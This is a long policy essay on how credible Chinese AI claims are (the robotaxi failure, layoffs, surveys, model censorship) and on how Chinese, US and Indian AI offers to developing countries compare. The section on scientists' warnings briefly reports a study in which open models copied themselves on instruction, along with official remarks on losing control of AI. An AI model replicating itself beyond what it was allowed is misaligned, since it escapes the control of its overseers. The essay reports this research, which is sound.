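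The admission was quick, but nobody could have hidden 100 cars blocking main roads. It is weak evidence of how candid officials would be if an AI system were misreading medical scans and the public had not noticed.

The cause of the failure was easier to keep quiet, and the public still has only a partial account of it. On 2 April a city transport official said that the findings would be made public. In July an article on the Chinese portal iFeng attributed the failure to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, while Carscoops cites an unnamed source who said that Baidu's engineers had ordered the cars to stop in order to collect data. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China began authorising robotaxis again in July, and some of the cars returned to Wuhan's suburbs in August. In early September, the Chinese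 news site FintecDaily noted that Apollo Go had still not disclosed what went wrong or how it had fixed it. A foreign city considering whether to license the service would want that information.

### Layoffs that companies may not blame on AI

Chinese officials now say a good deal in public about AI and jobs. Sheehan quotes a government safety framework from September 2025 that predicted "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". *China's Workers' Daily calls for AI labour protections* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the official trade union newspaper warned that AI threatened 70 million jobs. The newspaper also called for regulators to give unions and workers' representatives a greater say, according to Energy Connects' *AI Sparks Alarm in China With Call to Protect Worker Rights*. That month the newspaper of the party's main training school gave its front page to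 the economist Cai Fang, who suggests wider income support in Guo and Jia (2026), *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China*.

The strongest official statement came on 23 October 2026, when the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to "exercise prudence" about how widely and how fast they deploy AI in labour-intensive industries. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, believes that no body this senior had made such an unequivocal call before. These admissions deserve some weight because the government wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach more than 90 per cent of society by 2030, and so has little reason to exaggerate their harm to workers.

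Sheehan's informal surveys suggest that the worry about jobs is sincere. He asked roughly a dozen people who advise on Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks. They put jobs sixth in early 2024 and second two years later. The sample is very small, but the respondents were not writing for the public.

Evidence about particular companies is worse. Executives told the Taiwanese trade newspaper Digitimes that in late 2025 the Chinese government moved to stop companies from giving AI as a reason for layoffs (*China bars AI as official reason for layoffs*). The Manila Times' *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs as Beijing promotes AI adoption* (2026) describes companies under pressure not to push workers out too visibly. The executives' word is weaker evidence of a ban than a published order would be, but if they are right, a Chinese company's denial that AI caused its layoffs is almost worthless as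 evidence, since the company would have to deny it whether or not it was true.

Even without such an order, companies would have a reason to hide the role of AI in layoffs. In a Beijing case from December 2025, an arbitrator ruled that an employer's own decision to adopt AI was not a lawful ground for dismissal and ordered the company to pay 791,815 yuan, about 114,000 dollars. The following April, a Hangzhou court published a similar ruling in favour of a man who had refused a demotion after AI automated his job, according to Fortune (2026). These rulings protect workers, but they also give employers an incentive to cite some other reason for dismissals. So a shortage of openly AI-related layoffs in China does not prove censorship. American companies may have the opposite incentive, because investors may prefer to hear that a company is replacing staff with AI rather than losing customers.

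Workers have spoken about AI and their jobs under their own names. Fei Zhaojun, a Beijing programmer, told the Associated Press that his boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later, he and about 160 colleagues lost their jobs (Chan and Fu, 2026, *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders*). Fei did not criticise the government. He may have felt able to talk because he avoided doing so, or he may not blame the government.

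Official statistics are also a problem. China's statistics bureau stopped publishing youth unemployment in 2023, after the rate had reached 21.3 per cent, and resumed months later with a different method. The new measure reached a record 18.9 per cent in August 2025, and the bureau published that figure. Outsiders can therefore learn something from Chinese statistics, but they should expect them to be less dependable when the news is bad. Chinese economists may be a better guide than state media. Farquharson finds them nearly unanimous that AI will hurt employment in the near term, while the *People's Daily* has been promoting new jobs in data labelling and AI-generated video.

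### What the opinion surveys measure

Surveys find that Chinese people view AI much more favourably than Americans do and are more likely to use it. An essay in Asterisk magazine cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 per cent of Americans. In a 2025 study by the University of Queensland and KPMG, 88 per cent of Chinese respondents and 48 per cent of Americans used AI intentionally.

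The essay disputes the face-value reading of these answers, under which China's government could fairly say that its people welcome AI. In the 1990s Chinese state enterprises laid off more than 24 million workers, and many people concluded that those who failed to adapt would get no help. The anthropologist Xiang Biao describes the result as a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush to join each new trend for fear of being left behind. People with this mentality may call AI beneficial because they feel they have no choice, as an earlier generation did with learning English. The essay also mentions a survey in which 95 per cent were willing to accept AI and 49 per cent believed it would replace jobs.

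The essay is right that most of the questions cannot distinguish enthusiasm from fear, but it doesn't show that fear explains most of the difference between the two countries. Many Chinese people have seen technology improve their lives within a generation, and the essay accepts that some of the enthusiasm is real. Shujing He, a Beijing analyst whom Chan and Fu interviewed, sees far less hostility to AI in China than elsewhere.

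Censorship could distort the answers in two ways. Respondents might hide what they think, or they might think well of AI because they have heard little criticism of it. Political scientists can test for hiding with a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. When Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tried this in China, measured support for the Communist Party fell from over 90 per cent to between 50 and 70. People have less reason to lie about AI than about the party, so the gap would probably be smaller. A list experiment can't detect the second distortion, because those respondents are reporting what they really think.

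### Warnings from scientists and from Xi

Chinese scientists publish on serious AI risks, including risks from Chinese systems. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua University professor who won computing's highest prize, co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme AI risks. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two freely available models could make working copies of themselves when given suitable tools and told to do so. Meta's model succeeded in half of the trials, and the model from Alibaba, a Chinese company, succeeded in nine out of ten. Outsiders should take this kind of admission about a leading Chinese company's product seriously.

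Chinese state media also carry warnings of catastrophe. In September 2026 Guangming Online ran a *Global Times* report that three researchers at the American company Anthropic feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig 2026, *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*). The report shows that the subject is not taboo, but it is weaker evidence of openness because it was an American warning about an American company's work.

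Xi's language has changed too. In January 2026, at a Politburo session about future technologies in general, he raised the danger of losing control. In his Shanghai speech in July, he made his first known public reference to loss of control over AI in particular, according to Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, in DigiChina's *Forum*. Arcesati is unsure whether he meant what AI safety researchers usually mean, a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. In Chinese policy, "controllability" can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

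Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests in the same forum that Chinese leaders treated the safety of the most advanced models as a distant problem while Chinese models were behind. Now that those models are close to the best, Lu argues, China must engage with concerns that other countries share if it is to be a credible global leader. This gives Xi a reason to mention loss of control whether or not he is worried about it, so the 1 per cent in the calculation is too low for a diplomatic speech. His January remark is slightly better evidence, because he made it to officials at home. He did not admit in either remark that any Chinese system had gone wrong. An official explanation of the Wuhan failure would be more informative than either.

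### Secrecy outside China

In *On Epistemic Domination*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Keith Harris uses "epistemic domination" for a situation in which one party can control the evidence another receives, but not the other way round. Authoritarian states have a great deal of this power over their citizens. Harris points out that scientists and other specialists also have some of it, and that it can exist without bad intent.

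Some AI companies have also discouraged criticism or withheld safety information, which can make their reassurances no more reliable than a censored official's. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. While those agreements were in force, former employees' silence about safety was poor evidence that they had no concerns. In October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to the American company Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and Cruise at first left the dragging out of what it told federal regulators.

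But other people could contradict these companies. OpenAI dropped the agreements after journalists published them. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks of the accident, and the company later admitted that it had filed a false report. Neither company controlled the journalists or regulators, so their reports were independent evidence. In China the same party oversees the regulator, the courts and most of the press, so it can often silence all of them at once.

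Democratic governments also punish bad news. In August 2025 President Trump fired the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak job figures. The firing might make a statistician hesitate to report that AI was destroying jobs, and it gives outsiders some reason to trust reassuring American figures less. But the bureau kept publishing, and a former head whom Trump had appointed publicly condemned the dismissal. An official in Beijing who publicly condemned the suspension of the youth unemployment figures would have taken a much greater risk.

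## Whether the offers of China, the United States and India give developing countries a say

Governments can judge a foreign power's offers even if they doubt its statements. China, the United States and India have all said that they want other countries to share in AI, and all three have made offers to developing countries since 2024. Four questions apply to each: whether the recipients share in decisions about the help, whether the giver delivers it, whether recipients can leave or get the same thing elsewhere, and whether they can criticise the giver.

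An offer can be worth having even if the answer to all four questions is no, because countries can benefit from decisions they had no part in. But the complaint of exclusion is about who makes those decisions, so the benefits alone don't resolve it.

### China's training places, centres and weather warnings

Xi's pledge of 5,000 AI training places over five years comes to 1,000 a year, or about seven for each member of the G77. This is modest by China's standards, since at a summit with African leaders in 2024 he promised 60,000 places in all subjects over three years for Africa alone. Training seven people a year could still matter to a country with a small digital regulator if they learn skills such as how to test a system before the government buys it, but it would help much less if they only attend a week of company presentations.

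Recipients will have some influence over the training if they help choose the trainees and write the syllabus. WAICO could let them do this, since every member has a vote. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in November that China would push the organisation to focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. But China made this pledge on its own behalf and could equally well run the courses itself.

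The same uncertainty applies to the six regional AI centres. China already has a centre with Laos and another for the BRICS countries, which it set up in Shanghai in January 2025. A centre for the African Union would have to serve 55 countries, so a lot would depend on where it was and who appointed its director.

The weather-warning system that Xi offered to 30 countries will be the easiest pledge to check, because forecasters can compare its warnings with the weather. It is also fairly easy to replace, because Google and the European forecasting centre ECMWF have both published AI weather models that anyone can download. A poor country may still need help to run them and to get warnings to villages in time.

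China's record on earlier promises is mixed. In 2021 it promised to provide African countries with a billion doses of Covid vaccine and to import $300 billion of African goods over three years. Imports exceeded the target, but they were largely oil and metals that China wanted anyway. Vaccine deliveries fell far short, partly because demand dropped. On AI, China promised in September 2024 to hold ten training courses for developing countries by the end of 2025. A government that wants to know how useful the new places are could ask China who attended those courses, and ask the attendees what they learned.

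WAICO went from a vague proposal to a signed treaty within a year. In Asia Times (2026), Bilal Habib Qazi, an analyst in Islamabad, considers this real progress and thinks officials in Southeast Asia and the Arab world have good reason to take China's offer seriously. He adds that the harder test is whether the training, centres and technology arrive on the promised scale.

### Chinese models that anyone can download

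Free models are probably the most valuable thing China offers, although companies provide them rather than the government. Ng and Chan (2026) report in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* that people in developing countries find Chinese open models appealing and often cheaper than American ones, which are mostly closed. Anyone can download an open model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and run or alter the model on their own machines. Neither Beijing nor the company can take back a copy that a health ministry has downloaded, whereas a country that relies on an online service, American or Chinese, can lose access to it.

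Running the copy is harder. During the Shanghai conference, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, these take up 1.4 terabytes, which would nearly fill the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips, and running the model takes more memory still. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, count about 260 data centres in all of Africa and more than 4,400 in the United States. Many users will therefore have to rent a model from a cloud company, and could still lose access to it. Smaller open models run on a good laptop but are less capable.

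Chinese companies might also stop releasing their best models openly. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China gives two reasons: training is getting more expensive, and powerful open models are more dangerous. Schaefer took Xi's speech as a sign that China is not ready to give up open models yet, partly because they could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Rebecca Arcesati mentions media reports that China might restrict access to these models. Copies already downloaded would still work but would soon be out of date.

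Most of the dependence is now on American companies. A RAND analysis that Lean cites found that American language models received about 93 per cent of visits to major model websites in August 2025, and Chinese ones about 6 per cent. Those figures are more than a year old and leave out people who download a model and run it themselves, so they understate the use of Chinese models.

To measure political censorship, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models in a study published in 2026. DeepSeek's model refused to answer about 36 per cent of the questions and Baidu's about 32 per cent, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused under 3 per cent. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter and less accurate answers when they replied. A US government testing centre reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading official Chinese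 narratives four times as often as American models. The US government wants countries to buy American AI, so Pan and Xu's study is better evidence, though the models they tested are now old.

A clinic in Lusaka that uses a Chinese model to summarise patient notes may never notice the censorship, but a Zambian journalist who asks the same model about China's treatment of its critics probably will. The study's questions were about China, so it does not show whether Chinese models also avoid discussing the right to protest in other countries, as Basu suggests they might.

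In February 2025 the American company Perplexity removed some of this censorship by retraining DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions it had avoided, and published the new version for anyone to use. So open Chinese models leave more room for criticism than China's online services, where the provider can filter answers after the model has written them. But a small ministry might not know that a model needed retraining, let alone be able to do it.

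Johanna Costigan, who also contributed to the DigiChina forum, tests Xi's promises against the case of Taiwan. Xi said that AI should not undermine the cultural uniqueness of other nations. Taiwan is building a language model on its own government data, traditional Chinese characters and the languages of its ethnic minorities, partly to avoid depending on Chinese models. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project. Beijing would say that Taiwan is not another nation, so the example is not quite fair, but it suggests that China would put its political interests ahead of its promises if the two conflicted.

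### What the United States offered in 2024 and what it offers now

Under President Biden, the United States made offers similar to China's. In March 2024 it led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which linked the technology to sustainable development and the digital divide. That September the State Department and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, announced a Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI. They promised more than 100 million dollars for access to models, computing credits and training. The American government and companies had designed the scheme, so recipients had no more control over this money than over Xi's training places.

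The second Trump administration has mostly offered products. When Kratsios rejected global governance of AI at the UN in September 2025, he also said the United States would help its partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure. CSIS reads his remarks as sceptical even of voluntary agreements. At the New Delhi summit five months later, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack." The stack is everything an AI service needs, from chips to applications. Basu notes that in early 2026 the administration also left the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their cybersecurity.

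On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's European allies voted in favour, according to Newsday. The American representative insisted on a recorded vote and called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

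The United States had a coherent reason to oppose the panel, since it believed the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. But the panel can only assess evidence, not regulate. For a country with few AI researchers, it may be the best available source of advice that does not come from someone selling AI. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote.

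The main American offer is now the AI Exports Program, which Trump created by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies put together packages of hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications, and American officials decide which packages serve the national interest. The U.S. Department of Commerce calls the approved packages a "menu" that officials will offer to foreign buyers. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), approved packages may get government help with promotion, priority in export licence reviews, and referrals for federal financing.

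A buyer can choose among the packages on offer but does not help design them. The U.S. Department of Commerce also plans a second type of package, which companies will put together for a particular deal and which would give the buyer more influence. Delivery had barely begun by the summer. On 6 July, the Department said in its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) that it had received 78 applications and would review each of them.

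Complete packages are convenient for a government with few engineers, but they are hard to leave. If one group of companies supplies the chips, the model and the applications, replacing one may mean replacing all three. Chinese packages have the same problem. Cai and Guan recommend that developing countries insist on "non-lock-in" clauses in their agreements. Such a clause might guarantee that a health ministry could move its patient records and other data to another supplier without paying a penalty.

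### Pax Silica

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to strengthen AI supply chains with its partners. George Chen, a consultant whom Ng and Chan interviewed in Shanghai, thinks people can see WAICO as China's answer to it. But China had proposed WAICO five months before the launch, so only WAICO's timing or final form could be a response to Pax Silica.

By the end of June 2026 the group included 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. It uses a "hub-and-spoke" model, in which the United States makes separate agreements with each partner. This lets each country bargain over what it is good at, but makes it harder for the smaller partners to bargain together. WAICO makes joint bargaining easier because its members all sit on one council.

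In June, 35 economies signed a joint statement on AI that an American under secretary of state had issued. According to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026), they promised to regulate AI in a way that favours innovation, cooperate on research and chip supply chains, and look into exporting AI technology together. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the text as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A developing country that signs it gets closer to American technology but accepts the American position on how strictly to regulate AI, one of the main questions that AI governance is supposed to settle.

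The statement is not binding, so a country can still pass a strict law, though it is less clear whether doing so would be wise. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. Regulating American companies seems riskier than criticising the American government, which American allies do openly. Australia, Israel and South Korea all associated themselves with an EU statement that welcomed the UN panel, minutes after the Americans had voted against it.

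Pax Silica has produced "few tangible outcomes to date", according to Bean, who supports the initiative and works for the American affiliate of an Indian think tank. These outcomes include a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot project to modernise ports and customs, which will start in Panama. Other plans include an industrial zone in the Philippines and an investment fund. Bean warns that countries may choose other suppliers unless partners see clear benefits.

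The group may also be asking more of its members. According to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026), officials from ten countries, including India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), signed the declaration in November 2026. It aims to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. Depending on how the United States interprets it, the declaration could make it harder for a country like the UAE to work with Chinese companies as well.

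### India's summit

India presented the February 2026 AI Impact Summit as an event for the Global South. According to the South Centre, speakers wanted innovators from poorer countries to be "co-creators instead of consumers of AI". The New Delhi Declaration listed "democratising AI resources" first among its seven themes. Governments took note of several voluntary projects, including a collection of successful AI applications for other countries to copy and a shared set of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI.

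None of this is binding. The United States had refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit a year earlier, but it signed this one, as did China. The low demands made signing easier. Leaving is also very easy, because a signatory has no obligations and receives no benefits it could lose.

The summit's most concrete result came from AI developers, who promised to help governments understand how people use AI and to improve tests of how well their systems work in different languages and cultures. Better tests could help many people, since a model that performs well in English may give poor medical advice in Hausa. Although the summit was designed around the Global South, developers are to report their progress through existing schemes such as the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7, a group of rich countries, started.

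India gained a good deal from hosting the summit. More than half a million people attended, which helped India present itself as a leader of the developing world, and the title of the government's summary included "Major AI Investment Commitments". India called for AI to be available to everyone in the same week that it joined Pax Silica, a group for America's trusted partners. It joined at a ceremony in New Delhi on 20 February, the last day of the summit, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026).

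These aims need not conflict, and India may be able to argue for other developing countries from inside the group. But its place in Pax Silica does not help Lesotho or Fiji. India has also not always tolerated criticism. In February 2024 a reply from Google's Gemini included the claim that some experts had described Modi's policies as fascist, and an Indian minister said the reply broke the law. The government then told companies to get permission before releasing untested models in India, but dropped the requirement within weeks after an outcry.

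India was giving other developing countries practical help long before its summit. It has trained their officials since 1964, and the programme now offers roughly 10,000 places a year in all subjects. That is ten times the annual number of AI places Xi promised, though few of the Indian courses are about AI.

At the summit, Guterres asked for a 3-billion-dollar Global Fund for AI, which would give every country a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models. Such a fund could be better than any of the three powers' offers on most of the tests, because recipients could sit on its board and choose their own suppliers. It would cost about one per cent of the 286 billion dollars that private investors put into American AI in 2025, according to Cai and Guan. But contributions would be voluntary, and governments usually prefer to give help in their own name.

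### What developing countries have chosen

*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that no country had formally announced that it would join WAICO before the signing on 16 July. So Basu's judgement in May that developing countries had not backed it was fair at the time.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), by the Indian exam-coaching company Vajiram & Ravi, lists all 29 original signatories, and its list matches the regional totals that Reuters reported. The signatories include Malaysia, Cambodia, Myanmar, Oman, Algeria, Cameroon, Mozambique, Senegal, Lesotho and Zambia, as well as the larger countries that most news reports mentioned. Zambia already co-chaired the UN group on AI capacity-building with China, so its signature is not surprising.

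Counting the eight countries that signed at the end of July, seven of the eleven BRICS members have joined WAICO. The other four, India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, are not among the 37 signatories whose names are known. Nor are Nigeria, Mexico, Argentina, Bangladesh or the Philippines. Some may object to WAICO, while others may be waiting to see whether it does anything useful. Schaefer said in July that a broader range of countries would have to join before the organisation looked like a success. Vietnam and Tanzania have joined since then, but no rich democracy has.

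Several governments deal with both China and the United States:

| Country | With China | With the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Founding member of WAICO | Outside Pax Silica, but in the planned second phase of its ports project |
| Kazakhstan | Founding member of WAICO | Announced a deal in 2025 for Nvidia chips, reportedly worth about 2 billion dollars |
| UAE | Not a known signatory of WAICO, but works with China on AI | Member of Pax Silica, and signed the San Francisco Declaration |
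| India | Fellow member of BRICS, but stayed out of WAICO | Member of Pax Silica, and signed the San Francisco Declaration |

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the UAE's work with China as a sign that the United States is running out of time to offer a credible alternative. It also expects American products to compete with systems that countries like India build for themselves. These governments have more choice than the usual picture of two rival blocs suggests.

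Cai and Guan conclude that the Global South is "unlikely to coalesce" into a third power in AI governance soon, because its members differ too much in what they can do, whom they depend on and what rules they want. They group India, Brazil, the UAE and Saudi Arabia as states that try to shape their own rules. Most African Union members put development first, Southeast Asian countries try to balance different sets of rules, and small island states rely heavily on regional and UN bodies. Cai and Guan expect looser cooperation on particular issues, such as the price of computing power or data in local languages.

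This finding counts against China's claim to speak for the Global South, and it is more credible because it comes from a Chinese university. If the countries want different things, no country, including India, can represent them all on every question.

The report's main recommendation is more convenient for China. Cai and Guan argue that what matters most for inclusion is "not seats at the table but capability provision", which is mainly what China offers. They want developing countries to be able to evaluate models, regulate what they buy, build datasets and get computing power. The recommendation still has merit, because a government that can test a model can reject a bad one, and a vote in Shanghai or Geneva does not provide that kind of say. Capability and seats also support each other, because a delegation with its own test results will be harder to ignore.

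### Being used, or using the rivalry

On one reading, the three powers are using the recipients, because they already have much of what they wanted while the recipients mostly have promises. China has its founding members, the United States has 35 signatures on a statement that favours light regulation, and India has its prestige. Some of the roles the United States has in mind for its partners are also familiar. Bean describes the planned zone in the Philippines as a place to process minerals and assemble products at lower labour costs. Those jobs may be welcome, but they would not give Filipinos any influence over how American companies design AI.

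On the other reading, developing countries understand the rivalry behind these offers and are using it. Signing the WAICO agreement did not require Indonesia to refuse American help, and a country courted by both powers can ask each for more. Countries can also have reasons to join that do not depend on admiring China. According to ITEdgeNews, the African organisation TICON Africa argues that membership would let African countries help shape AI standards instead of relying on ones from outside the continent.

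Zambia and Tanzania have used such a rivalry before. In the 1960s Western governments and the World Bank declined to pay for a railway from Zambia's copper mines to the Tanzanian coast. China built it in the 1970s with an interest-free loan. The line later fell into disrepair, and for decades it carried far less than its builders had planned. Chinese companies are now preparing to restore it, while the United States is financing a competing route through Angola. Zambia could end up with two working railways because China and the United States distrust each other.

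The second reading fits the larger countries best. India could join Pax Silica, stay out of WAICO and remain in BRICS because both sides want its market and its engineers. Malaysia has had less freedom. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that Malaysia would build a national AI system on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and the government withdrew the announcement a day later, after it had attracted attention in Washington. Malaysia still signed the WAICO agreement the next year. Lesotho has little that either power badly needs, apart from its vote in international organisations, and would find it much harder to bargain over the terms of a training course or a data centre. Cai and Guan describe the general position as "limited but meaningful agency", which seems about right, though the limits are much tighter for some countries than for others.

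Even the larger countries benefit from the rivalry only while it lasts. Ng and Chan report that the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI development and governance after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. An agreement between them on the most dangerous systems could make everyone safer, but it could also settle important rules without India, Brazil or Zambia and leave those countries with less to bargain with.
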